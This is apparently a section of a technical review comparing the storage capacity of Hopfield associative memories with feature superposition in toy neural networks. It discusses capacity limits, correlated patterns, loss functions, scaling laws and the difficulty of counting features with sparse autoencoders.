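The researchers then proved that if the total equals m exactly, the features must fall into groups that occupy subspaces at right angles to one another, and each group must form a tight frame within its own subspace. This accounts for the triangles, pentagons and other shapes in the earlier experiments. The real runs only approximate the condition, and at high sparsity a few features spread across several subspaces.

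A total close to m is much stronger evidence that training organises the directions in wide models than in narrow ones. With 16 dimensions, 1,024 random unit directions would reach about 98% of m, because they cover so small a space almost evenly. With 512 dimensions, they would reach only about 67%. A model without superposition can also reach the full total by giving m features a dimension each and ignoring the rest. The totals in the sweep therefore show that trained toy models leave little of their space unused, but they don't show how the features share it. Ivanov and colleagues verified the condition only in toy models, and their explanation of why the arrangements persist during training is still a hypothesis.

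The shapes depend on details of the training. According to Shi and colleagues, one version of the toy model with a different loss function favours a single large group over many small ones. Random starting weights can also cause several features to share a neuron, even in layers with enough room for every feature, and penalties that encourage sparse activity can then keep them there. A learned arrangement is therefore not always the best one for the task.

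### Correlated items

Correlations between items ruin Hebbian storage but can help a trained feature code. This is often cited as the clearest difference between associative memory and superposition, but the harm to storage comes from the Hebbian rule, not from associative memory in general.

Suppose 20 patterns are variations on one prototype, each matching it at a random 75% of the units. Any two of them then have an overlap of about 0.25. When the network is in pattern 1, each of the other patterns adds about 0.25 times its own value to the input of every unit. Three quarters of those values match the prototype, so each pattern pushes a unit towards the prototype by 0.125 on average. Together, the 19 other patterns push it by about 2.4, compared with a signal of 1 from pattern 1 itself.

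This push does no harm at the units where pattern 1 agrees with the prototype. At the other 25%, it opposes the signal, and about 93% of those units flip at the first update, so the network loses most of what made pattern 1 different from the rest. A larger network would have the same problem, because the push depends on the number of patterns, not the number of units. Random crosstalk would be negligible at such a low load.

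The pseudoinverse rule stores the same 20 patterns exactly, since they are still linearly independent. Gardner's limit rises above 2 when patterns are correlated in this way. The patterns contain the information needed to keep them apart, but the Hebbian rule does not use it.

For features, the simplest case is two that always occur together at the same strength, x, in a layer with one dimension. If both have the direction 1/√2 (about 0.71), the hidden value is 1.41x, and reading either feature gives 0.71 × 1.41x = x, which is correct. Half of that readout comes from the feature itself and half from crosstalk. If one feature occurs without the other, both readouts are half its strength.

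In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) call such crosstalk constructive interference and looked for it in more realistic data. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. They trained the same kind of ReLU autoencoder as in the toy model on about 1.6 million inputs.

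In a layer of 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, restored them. In a model with 1000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle, with seasonal words near the months in which they are common. "December" therefore contributes to the readout of "Christmas". If all twelve months appear in the same text, their contributions to "Christmas" cancel out.

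Prieto and colleagues explain the role of weight decay by comparing the total squared weights of two kinds of code. The first keeps n features readable by using a ReLU to filter out the crosstalk. This requires directions of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about n. The second uses the correlations between features, and if the data vary mainly along m directions, it needs a total of only m. Weight decay therefore favours the second code, and so does a very narrow layer.

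In a smaller experiment, the learned code changed with the width of the layer. The data had 12 features whose correlations formed a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model reproduced the circle. With six to ten, it arranged the features in antipodal pairs and filtered out the negative crosstalk. With 12, it gave every feature its own direction.

These models provide a plausible explanation for similar clusters and circles in language models. But they are much simpler than language models and only have to reproduce a list of words. The benefit also depends on new data having the same correlations as the training data. If a text mentions December but has nothing to do with Christmas, the same overlap adds a false signal, which the ReLU may not remove.

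### Where the two kinds of weights coincide

The constructive codes are connected to the pseudoinverse rule. Without its ReLU, the toy model is a linear autoencoder, and its best possible map WᵀW is a projection that keeps the part of the input lying along the directions of greatest variation and removes the rest. If the training data consist of P linearly independent patterns, and the hidden layer has P dimensions and no bias, this map returns every pattern unchanged and removes anything at right angles to all of them. The pseudoinverse rule gives the same matrix from a formula, provided each unit's weight to itself is included, as minimising the autoencoder's error does.

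In this comparison, the memory's units correspond to the autoencoder's features, and the memory's stored patterns correspond to whole training inputs. The autoencoder's weights store its training inputs in the same sense that the memory's weights store patterns.

The projection alone doesn't produce attractors. It removes the part of an error that lies outside the space spanned by the patterns, but repeating it doesn't remove the part within that space. The Hopfield network needs its sign function to remove that part. In an autoencoder, a different nonlinear function can do this.

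### Attractors from gradient descent

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) demonstrated this with ordinary autoencoders in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*. They trained a network with ten layers of 1,024 units to reproduce 500 small photographs with an error below 10⁻⁸. The network had many more parameters than it needed to fit them. They then fed each output back in as the next input, although they had never trained the network for this.

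For a photograph to be an attractor, the function must shrink small differences around it. Fitting the photographs perfectly would not have guaranteed this, because a function that returns every input unchanged also fits them perfectly but leaves damaged images damaged. In one dimension, the function shrinks small differences if its slope is between −1 and 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, an error of 0.1 falls to 0.05, and applying the function again reduces it to 0.025.

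For images, the Jacobian matrix takes the place of the slope. It describes how each output changes with each input, and small errors shrink with repetition if all its eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value. The researchers found that all 500 photographs met this condition. Repeated passes also restored many photographs from heavily damaged copies. Starting from 60,000 other images or random inputs revealed no spurious attractors, though some of their other networks had them.

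In tests with 100 small images, attractors appeared with several activation functions, including the ReLU, and several versions of gradient descent, whenever training reached a low enough error. But Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the result only for networks trained on a single example. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (2020) found that with several examples, whether attractors form depends on the size of the input vectors, so the single-example case can't fully explain why they form.

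Gradient descent can thus build an associative memory even when the training objective doesn't specify one. These autoencoders were trained on a short, fixed list of examples and had enough parameters to fit each one almost perfectly. The toy model, by contrast, is trained on randomly generated combinations of features and has too few dimensions to reproduce all of them, so training puts little pressure on it to shrink the differences between neighbouring inputs.

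Kernel-trained Hopfield networks separate the effect of training from the effect of the design even more clearly. Tamamori (2025), in *Quantitative attractor analysis of high-capacity kernel Hopfield networks*, replaced the usual weighted sum with

input to unit i = Σ_μ α_μi K(s, ξ_μ)

where K is a kernel, a function that measures the similarity between the current state s and a stored pattern, and the α_μi are adjustable coefficients. The kernel in these experiments falls off rapidly with distance, so patterns far from the current state have little influence.

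In one version, gradient descent set the coefficients. In networks of 500 units, recall was nearly perfect up to a load of 4 for cues with little damage. The other version found the coefficients by solving a set of linear equations. In networks of 100 units, the two versions performed about equally well, but solving the equations was 10 to 100 times faster. With a plain dot product as the kernel and no penalty on large coefficients, those equations give the pseudoinverse rule. So the high capacity comes from the kernel, and gradient descent was one way to find suitable coefficients.

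Gardner's limit of 2 applies to units that take a weighted sum of the other units' values. Tamamori's network instead keeps all the patterns and compares the state with each of them at every update, so its load of 4 doesn't contradict the limit. At that load, the network of 500 units keeps 2000 patterns and a million coefficients, whereas an ordinary network of the same size has about 250,000 weights, even if the two weights between each pair of units can differ.

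### Feature codes without training

Conversely, some feature codes use untrained directions. The earlier calculations with 100,000 features in 1000 dimensions used random directions and still gave accurate readouts when few features were active. Frady and colleagues' model of working memory also uses a random codebook.

Compressed sensing guarantees, as Shi and colleagues explain, that if at most k of n features are active and have suitable random directions, a sparse solver can recover all their strengths exactly from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k). A single linear readout can also work with suitable fixed directions if a small error is allowed, but the number of dimensions it needs grows roughly as k² log n. With ten active features out of 100,000, k log(n/k) is about 92 and k² log n is about 1,150, leaving out constant factors.

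Training the directions matters most when there are few of them or when the features have structure that training can use. The pentagon has 25% less total squared overlap than five random directions in a plane would have on average. For 100,000 directions in 1000 dimensions, even the best arrangement has only about 1% less than random directions. At that size, any large gain from training must come mostly from matching the directions to how important the features are and how often they occur together.

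## What counts as success: exact recall or low average loss

Matching feature directions to importance and frequency helps because the toy model's training objective weights some errors more than others. Capacity figures for Hopfield networks usually weight all patterns and units equally and limit how many units may be wrong. Changing that limit, which has no counterpart in the toy model's objective, can change a memory's capacity several times over.

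### Exact and tolerant recall

By 1985, researchers had two seemingly conflicting answers for how many patterns a Hopfield network of N units can store. Hopfield's simulations and noise estimates pointed to between 0.1N and 0.2N patterns. Weisbuch and Posner had proved that the patterns are stable only up to N/(2 ln N), a fraction of N that shrinks as the network grows. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, showed that both answers are right, because Hopfield's allows a few wrong units and Weisbuch and Posner's allows none.

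At low load, the expected number of wrong units in a recalled pattern is

wrong units ≈ N √(P/(2πN)) exp(−N/(2P))

The share of wrong units depends only on the load P/N, but their number also grows with N. At a load of 0.05, about four units in a million are wrong. A network of 1000 units therefore nearly always recalls a pattern exactly, while a network of a million units gets about four units wrong each time. The number of errors stays near zero as N grows only if the exponential shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. That requires N/(2P) to be at least ln N, which limits P to N/(2 ln N).

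*The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) derives this limit rigorously for exact recall of most of the patterns. If the network must recall every pattern exactly, the limit falls by half, to N/(4 ln N), because an error could occur in any of the almost N² units across all P patterns, instead of the N units of a single pattern, and ln N² is twice ln N.

| Criterion | Limit for large N | N = 1000 | N = 1,000,000 |
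|---|---|---|---|
| Every pattern exactly right | N/(4 ln N) | 36 | 18,000 |
| Most patterns exactly right | N/(2 ln N) | 72 | 36,000 |
| At most about 1.5% of units wrong | 0.138N | 138 | 138,000 |

The tolerant limit is about twice the limit for most patterns at 1000 units and nearly four times at a million, and the ratio keeps growing with N. At the tolerant limit, a network of a million units gets about 15,000 units wrong in each pattern.

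More updates would not remove these errors, because flipping a few units to agree better with the other patterns slightly lowers the network's energy. Amit and colleagues calculate an energy per unit of −0.5014 for the recalled state at the limit, compared with −0.5 for the exact pattern. They also apply a stricter criterion, that the recalled states have the lowest energy of all, which holds only up to 0.051N. Between 0.051N and 0.138N the network can still recall its patterns, but some states unrelated to any pattern have lower energy.

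### Why an overloaded memory loses every pattern

Just above 0.138N patterns, the network loses all of them at once because errors cause more errors. A wrong unit reduces the state's overlap with the correct pattern, which weakens the signal at every other unit. Because the unit flipped towards the other patterns, it also increases the state's overlap with them, which adds to the crosstalk. Both effects make further units flip.

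The equations of Amit and colleagues for a noise-free network include both effects. If m is the overlap with the correct pattern, they can take the form

m = 1 − 2Q( m / √(rP/N) )

r = 1/(1 − C)²

This is the earlier formula for a single update, except that it describes the final state and multiplies the crosstalk variance by a factor r. The crosstalk grows with C, which measures how many units have inputs so close to zero that a small change would flip them.

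At a load of 0.10, r is only about 1.04, and feedback raises the share of wrong units from 0.08% to 0.10%. At 0.138, r is about 1.5, and the share rises from 0.4% to roughly 1.5%. Beyond that load the only solution is m = 0, so the overlap drops abruptly from 0.967 to 0. If r stayed at 1, the overlap would decline gradually and reach zero at a load of 0.64, the misleading figure from the earlier, simpler formula. The growth of the crosstalk therefore lowers the limit and makes the failure abrupt.

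Every pattern fails at the same load because the equations depend only on the total number of patterns. A network of 10,000 units can recall 1,300 random patterns with few errors. After it stores another 200, it can no longer usefully recall any of the 1,500.

The collapse is slightly less complete in simulations. *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987) reports that some overlap with the stored patterns remains when the load exceeds the limit, but with too many errors for useful recall. The collapse is also specific to Hebbian weights, since the pseudoinverse rule and Gardner's best possible weights keep patterns stable at much higher loads.

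### Dropping a feature or sharing a dimension

Because the toy model's objective is an average, the model can fail completely on rare inputs and still count as successful.

In the earlier example of two features in one dimension, each present with probability p at strength 1, both readouts fail when the features coincide. Sharing the dimension therefore gives an average loss of 2p², while keeping one feature and dropping the other gives an average loss of p. Sharing gives the lower loss whenever p is below one half. If success required exact recall on every input, the shared code would fail at any p above zero.

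In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) allow a slightly better way to drop a feature, in which the network uses the bias to always output the feature's average value. This reduces the loss from p to p − p² and lowers the break-even point from one half to one third. They also let strengths vary. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the weaker of the two active features often causes only a small error, and the break-even point rises to 4/7.

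Importance and frequency also affect the choice. In the next table, feature 1 has importance 1, both strengths are 1, and the network uses the bias if it drops feature 2.

| Probability of feature 1 | Probability of feature 2 | Importance of feature 2 | Cost of sharing | Cost of dropping feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.090 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.0099 |
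| 0.6 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.0099 |

An unimportant feature is not worth keeping if it interferes with an important one, but a rare feature can be, because it seldom interferes with the feature it shares with. Dropping feature 2 adds less loss when it is rare, but so does sharing, in nearly the same proportion. The frequency of the feature it would share with matters more, as the last two rows show.

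### From partial to full representation

Guo and colleagues studied the same choice in much larger toy models. One set of experiments used 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with 50 active on average. The researchers varied the width, m, and measured the length of each feature's direction after training.

In narrow layers the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions that had almost vanished. Since all the features were alike, nothing in the data determined which ones the network dropped. As the width increased, the network represented more features, until every feature had a direction of about the same length. Even the narrow layers were in superposition, because the number of represented features always exceeded m.

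The width at which the layer starts to represent the last features grows roughly as k ln(n/k), where k is the average number of active features. For these experiments, that is about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. The formula matches the compressed-sensing requirement mentioned earlier, but Guo and colleagues derive it from the loss caused by representing a feature. Crosstalk makes this loss high in a narrow layer, while the loss from dropping a feature doesn't depend on the width.

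Well below this width, most of the error comes from dropped features. It grows in proportion to k and hardly depends on the width. Well above it, the total squared error per input is approximately

2σ² (k²/m) ln(n/k)

where σ² is the variance of an active feature's strength. With these 10,000 features and 1000 dimensions, the formula gives about 9, compared with 67 if the layer represented nothing. The variance appears because no single rescaling can undo the effect of the bias at every strength.

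An overloaded feature layer therefore fails very differently from an overloaded Hopfield network. The number of features it represents changes continuously with its width, and a layer too narrow for all of its features can still represent many of them. If some features are more frequent than others, the layer tends to drop the rare ones first. A Hebbian network adds every pattern it receives to its weights, so it cannot preserve old patterns by leaving out new ones.

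The estimates rely on a Gaussian approximation for crosstalk and work best for large, sparse models with similar features. Guo and colleagues have not tested the transition directly in language models.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds without this approximation, but for a different model. The model has no bias, its feature strengths are symmetric around zero, and its readout raises each dot product to an odd power q instead of applying a ReLU. The power suppresses small crosstalk; with q = 3, an overlap of 0.1 contributes only 0.001.

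Their bounds concern how much loss the network removes, compared with returning zero for every feature. This is of order pm without superposition and at most of order pm^q with it. The second bound holds because, when q = 3 for example, (w_i · h)³ is a weighted sum of the m³ products of three coordinates of h. A cubic readout of m numbers is therefore a linear readout of m³ numbers, each of which can remove loss of order p.

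For more than m^q features and a sufficiently large width, the proof also guarantees that some choice of directions removes at least the smaller of pm^q and mp^(1/q) from the loss, again ignoring constant factors. The upper and lower bounds agree when p is below about 1/m^q, which is one in a million for a cubic model with 100 dimensions. In that range, superposition can remove about 10,000 times as much loss as separate directions, but if the data had ten million features, even the best network could remove only about a tenth of the total. For less sparse data, the bounds are far apart. At p = 0.001, the lower bound is 10 and the upper bound is 100, if the strengths have a suitably bell-shaped distribution, while separate directions would remove only 0.1.

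These results show how much total error the model can remove, but not how many features it can hold, because a network can remove the same amount of error by representing a few features well or many poorly.

### How fast the loss falls with width

Whether a network drops features or lets them share dimensions also affects how much a wider layer helps. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy models in which the i-th most common feature had a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, so frequency fell more steeply when α was larger. They controlled superposition by changing the weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shortened the directions of less important features and led the network to drop them. Negative weight decay pushed every direction towards length 1, so the network kept nearly all the features.

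When the network dropped features, the loss was close to the total frequency of the dropped features multiplied by their average squared strength. In the ideal case, the network keeps the m most common features, and for α above 1 the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13%. When the network kept nearly all of the features, doubling the width approximately halved the loss, which fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions because the average squared overlap between feature directions is about 1/m.

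The 1/m law holds only if the frequencies don't fall too steeply. If they do, rare features with large overlaps account for most of the loss. Liu and colleagues summarise their measurements with the exponent max{1, 2(α − 1)}, which rises above 1 when α exceeds 1.5. They explain the two extremes but cannot derive the formula that joins them.

The toy models also differ in how loss grows with k, the number of active features. Liu and colleagues found that loss was roughly proportional to k, while Guo and colleagues found that it grew nearly as k² in wide layers. The range of k may explain the difference. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with 1000 features and α = 1, k could not exceed about 7.5. If inputs rarely contain more than one active feature, raising k mainly increases the number of inputs that have any crosstalk. Once several features are active together, raising k also increases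 the crosstalk on each of them.

To test the prediction in language models, Liu and colleagues treated each vocabulary token as a feature and the corresponding row of the output matrix as its direction. They examined OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^b and found b = 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results.

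These exponents are close to 1 but are only moderate evidence for the explanation. Wider language models are usually deeper too, so the fit does not isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss from limited depth may fall at a similar rate, but they have no formula for it. They also found that the average squared overlap between token directions fell roughly as 1/m, but the same would be true of random directions. Tokens are also at best a stand-in for the more abstract features inside the model.

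With a fixed number of stored patterns, a Hopfield network benefits far more from extra width than a feature layer does. For 100 patterns, increasing the width N from 1000 to 2000 reduces the share of units that flip at the first update from about 0.08% to 0.0004%, a factor of 200. The sign function removes small disturbances, so errors fall exponentially as N grows. In a feature layer, even small disturbances add to the average squared error.

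### How the exponent of the loss changes the outcome

The choice to square the errors affects which solution has the lower loss. Suppose a network can either get one output right and miss the other by 1, or miss both by 0.8. Under squared error, the loss is 1 for the first option and 1.28 for the second. With fourth powers, the loss is still 1 for the first but only 0.82 for the second. A higher power gives large errors more weight relative to moderate ones, so it favours spreading the error across outputs.

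One example is *compressed computation*, a task in which a layer has to compute more functions than it has neurons. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gave a network 100 input features and 50 ReLU neurons, and the network had to output the ReLU of every feature. Each feature was active with probability 0.02 and, when active, had a value between −1 and 1.

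With squared error as the loss, the network learned half of the 100 features almost perfectly and ignored the other half, but with the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well. The researchers measured this difference by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean. If half the features have no error and the other half all have the same error, the coefficient is exactly 1.

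| Power of the error in training | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 |
| 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 | 0.028 to 0.046 |

In the network trained on fourth-power loss, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Learning half of the features perfectly and ignoring the rest would have made that loss about 28 times as high.

The researchers calculated each feature's error only on inputs where its value was positive. The table therefore excludes false signals on absent features, even though those errors also count in training. Training with squared error also may not have reached the lowest squared error possible.

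Squared error does not always lead a network to drop features. For 100 features and 50 dimensions, with p = 0.02 and all strengths equal to 1, the storage model of Elhage and colleagues could put the features into 50 antipodal pairs. Each pair would add an expected squared error of 0.0008, compared with about 0.02 if the model dropped one of the pair's features. The ReLU comes last in the storage model and can remove crosstalk from the output, whereas in compressed computation the ReLU neurons come before a linear output layer, which cannot filter out crosstalk. Whether a network drops features therefore depends on its task and design as well as on the loss.

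### Judging a memory by weighted loss

One could object that none of this separates memories from feature codes, since a memory can also have an average loss. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) studies such a memory. The memory stores pairs of inputs and outputs in a single matrix, as the linear associative memory does, and retrieves the output with the highest score. The i-th most common input has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, and the loss is the probability of retrieving a wrong output.

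With random vectors of d dimensions, a good strategy is to store only about the d most common pairs, all with equal weight. The loss is then roughly the total frequency of the remaining inputs, which falls as 1/d^(α−1). Liu and colleagues found the same law for feature layers that drop their rare features. Storing every pair with a weight equal to its frequency works less well, because crosstalk from common pairs overwhelms the rare ones. The loss then falls as 1/d^((α−1)/(2α)). For α = 2, doubling d halves the loss under the first strategy but reduces it by only about 16% under the second.

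We can do the same calculation for a Hopfield network. Suppose users request any of 10,000 random patterns from a 1000-unit network, choosing the i-th most popular with a frequency proportional to 1/i.

| Patterns stored | Share of requests for a stored pattern | Quality of recall |
|---|---|---|
| 36 most popular | 43% | Nearly always exact for all patterns |
| 72 most popular | 50% | Exact for most patterns |
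| 130 most popular | 56% | A few units wrong |
| All 10,000 | 100% | No useful recall |

By this measure, storing 130 patterns instead of 36 answers only 13% more of all requests, although the number of patterns more than triples.

Exact recall and average loss are therefore not fixed properties of the two kinds of system, as the objection says. A limit such as 0.138N still cannot estimate how many features a layer can hold, because that limit allows a certain share of wrong units, while the toy model minimises average error and may drop whole features. Using the same loss for both would remove that mismatch but not the difference in how they respond to overload. Someone has to choose which 130 patterns to give the Hebbian network, whereas the toy model learns which features to drop during training.

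## What is being counted: patterns on a list and features without one

Patterns stored in a Hebbian network are easy to count because each is a complete state, with a value for every unit, and the experimenter has the full list. The experimenter can therefore choose 130 patterns to store. A limit such as 0.138N patterns also depends on that list, since the limit is meaningful only if people agree on what counts as one pattern.

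An experimenter can test whether a Hopfield network has stored pattern 17 by setting the units to that pattern, running the updates and checking whether the state changes. This test doesn't work for a feature because a feature is only one component of an activation vector. A layer can't represent only "floppy ear", since a picture with a floppy ear also has a background, a colour and many other features.

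Components are also harder to count than states. A memory that stores a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle has four patterns. It could have four features (red, blue, square and circle) or two (colour and shape, each with a positive or negative value). With ten such two-valued properties, there are 1,024 possible patterns but only 10 or 20 features.

Researchers have the list of features for the toy model of superposition, but in a language model they must infer the features from the activations. Several simpler models fall between the Hopfield network and the language model, and these can store either whole patterns or features, depending on the data or the energy function.

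### Patterns built from features

Negri, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model*, gave a Hopfield network patterns that were combinations of hidden features. They drew D random features, each a list of N values of +1 or −1. To make a pattern, they multiplied every feature by a random Gaussian coefficient, added the results and took the sign at each unit:

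ξ_μi = sign( Σ_k c_μk f_ki )

Here f_ki is the value of feature k at unit i, and c_μk is the coefficient of feature k in pattern μ. The ordinary Hebbian rule stored P of these patterns, and the network never received the features themselves.

With few patterns, the network works as a normal memory and the patterns are attractors. As P grows, recall fails, and it fails at a lower load than for independent patterns because patterns that share features are correlated. The attractors then resemble neither patterns nor features. If D/N is below about 0.138, storing still more patterns leads to another abrupt change, called the learning transition, after which the features are attractors.

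An overloaded memory can start to work again because patterns that share a feature all push the network towards it. Suppose the network is in the state given by feature 1. A pattern with a positive coefficient for feature 1 has a positive overlap with this state and pushes the units towards it. A pattern with a negative coefficient has a negative overlap, but its values also tend to be the reverse of feature 1, so the two signs cancel and it pushes the units in the same direction. These pushes add up in proportion to P, while the contribution from the random remainder of the patterns grows only as √P.

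In a rough estimate for 1000 units and 30 features, the typical crosstalk with 100 patterns is 0.72 times the signal, and about 80 units would flip at the first update. With 1000 patterns, the ratio falls to 0.28 and about 0.2 units would flip. Adding patterns reduces the crosstalk until only the part from the other features remains. The variance of that part relative to the signal is D/N, which is the P/N law with features in place of patterns. In the limit of many patterns, the weights are proportional to those the Hebbian rule would produce from the features directly, which is why 0.138 appears again.

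The units and the learning rule stay the same throughout, but recall comes to depend on D instead of P. The predicted learning transition agrees well with simulations at D/N = 0.03. Negri and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation for the storage limit needs corrections, though these may be small when there are few features.

In *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024) found that patterns in networks of 32,000 units became stable again when they stored even more. Combinations of the same features that the network had never received also became stable. The researchers explain these attractors as mixtures, like the three-pattern mixtures described earlier but made of features. Most of the stored patterns combined only a few features, and combinations of more features needed more training patterns to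 become stable.

The number of attractors is therefore a poor guide to the number of features. By the earlier count of three-pattern mixtures, a large enough network could have about 1.3 million attractors built from 100 features. Finding the features without a list is also difficult. The simulations started the network in a known feature and checked whether it stayed there. Kalaj and colleagues know of no way to find the features without such information, because a network started from a random state usually settles into something unrelated.

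The same problem arises with real data. *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data* (2024) applies a different learning rule to images of handwritten digits. With few training images, the network stored them perfectly but failed on new ones. With many, its attractors had an overlap of about 0.75 with both training and new images, meaning that attractor and image matched at about 87% of the units. The attractors seem to reflect structure that the digits share, but nobody has a list of the true features of handwritten digits to compare them with.

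### From features to prototypes

In modern Hopfield networks, the steepness of the energy function affects what each stored vector represents. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, used the energy

E = −Σ_μ F(ξ_μ · s)

where F(x) is xⁿ for positive x and 0 otherwise. They trained networks with 2,000 memory vectors to recognise handwritten digits. The memory vectors were not training images. They started as random numbers, and gradient descent adjusted them to reduce classification errors.

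With n = 2 or 3, the memory vectors didn't look like digits. Most voted for three to five of the ten digit classes, as expected of a feature that several digits share. With n = 30, most looked like whole digits or large parts of them, and more than 40% voted for a single class. Krotov and Hopfield call these prototypes.

The change occurs because a steep function lets the best match dominate. If one memory vector has 90% of the overlap of the best match, it contributes 81% as much to the energy when n = 2, but only 4% as much when n = 30. Several vectors can therefore share the information about a digit at n = 2, while nearly all of it has to be in one vector at n = 30. For more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, no other vector contributed even 90% as much to the classification as the leading one.

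All of these networks have 2,000 memory vectors, but the vectors represent different things. Each prototype is a complete description of a digit, while features are parts that can be combined in many more than 2,000 ways. The toy model of superposition uses a ReLU, which corresponds to n = 2, so it falls at the feature end of the range.

But the exponent alone doesn't determine whether prototypes appear. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) reports them in the classical network, where n is also 2. They can appear when a network stores many distorted copies of the same original. As *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) explains, such a network may recall the original even though it never received it. The number of stored patterns is then much larger than the number of things the network can recall.

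### Storing data points or features

The toy model can also store whole examples. Anthropic's researchers trained it on fixed sets of T examples instead of an endless supply of new ones. The data had 10,000 features, each present with probability 0.001, so an example contained about ten of them. The hidden layer had two dimensions.

With few examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the hidden vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The model had stored each example, a combination of about ten features, as a single item. With many examples, five of the features formed a pentagon, and the model largely ignored the other 9,995.

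In a follow-up experiment, Adam Jermyn found that models with different sparsities switched from storing examples to learning features once each feature had appeared about ten times, which would take about 10,000 examples here. But training doesn't always reach the solution with the lowest loss. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, a note on preliminary results, reports that storing examples gives the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. Between about 1,000 and 500,000, the best solution gradually changes from storing single examples to storing clusters of examples that share features, and these clusters are still distinct from the features that generated the data.

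One model can also store both examples and features. In another of Jermyn's experiments, one example appeared five times in a set of 30,000. The model stored this example and four features, instead of the five features it would otherwise have stored. Someone who counted all five directions as features would overcount the features by one. Nobody has shown how often this happens in real networks.

### Counting with sparse autoencoders

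To estimate a language model's features, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder and treat its directions as candidate features. Each direction belongs to a unit called a latent. Researchers choose how many latents the autoencoder has, so counting them does not measure how many features the model has.

Autoencoders of different sizes can divide the same activations differently. Shi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can score well on standard tests while splitting one feature into several latents. Among the documented problems, they also list instability between random seeds, which determine the starting weights.

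A small example shows why sparsity encourages such changes. Suppose a network represents dogs by one direction and adds a second, perpendicular direction when the dog is a poodle. Describing a poodle with one latent for each direction takes two latents at strength 1, for a total activity of 2. A single latent halfway between the directions can describe it at strength 1.41. A penalty on total activity therefore favours the single latent, and the latent for dogs no longer activates on poodles. With more latents, the autoencoder can treat other breeds the same way, which increases the number of active latents across the data although the network hasn't changed.

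Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, describes earlier research that found this effect, called absorption, in language models. That research also found that changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity didn't remove it.

Bal's own experiments used a toy model with known features, so he could check the count. The model had eight hidden dimensions for 32 features, and it represented 22 of them and dropped the other ten. He trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the model's hidden vectors and allowed only a fixed number of latents to be active on each input. He counted a feature as recovered if the cosine between its direction and some latent's direction was at least 0.9 in absolute value. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

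| Latents allowed per input | Reconstruction error | Features recovered, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.0106 | 22 |

The autoencoders with the lowest reconstruction error recovered the fewest features. In eight dimensions, a combination of 13 latents can rebuild almost any vector, so the latents' directions don't need to match the features. A researcher without the list of features has only the reconstruction error to go by, and might choose the worst of these dictionaries. The number of recovered features also varied between random seeds, with a standard deviation of about three when six latents were allowed.

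Even a latent that matches a feature's direction may not detect that feature. If two features form an antipodal pair, a latent for one has a cosine of −1 with the other, which counts as a perfect match when the sign is ignored. But the ReLU keeps that latent at zero when only the other feature is present. Bal found that 17 of 22 matched latents in a poor autoencoder never became active when their feature was present, compared with two in a well-trained one.

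These experiments are small, and Bal describes the toy model as an easy case. He also tested 83 concepts on a published autoencoder for GPT-2. Only seven had a matching latent, and a few latents were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. The low count may partly reflect his choice of concepts, so it isn't an estimate of how many features GPT-2 has.

### What the guarantees require

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that an autoencoder generally fails to recover the true features unless they are so sparse that two almost never occur together. In one of its examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so a count of active features gives two instead of three, and the strongest feature looks weaker than the first.

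Their theorem on when the solution is unique also requires the autoencoder to have exactly as many latents as there are features, so a researcher would already need to know the number of features to meet this condition. The theorem further assumes that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. A space of m dimensions can hold at most 2m such directions, so the theorem covers neither the pentagon, which has five features in two dimensions, nor 100,000 features in 1000 dimensions.

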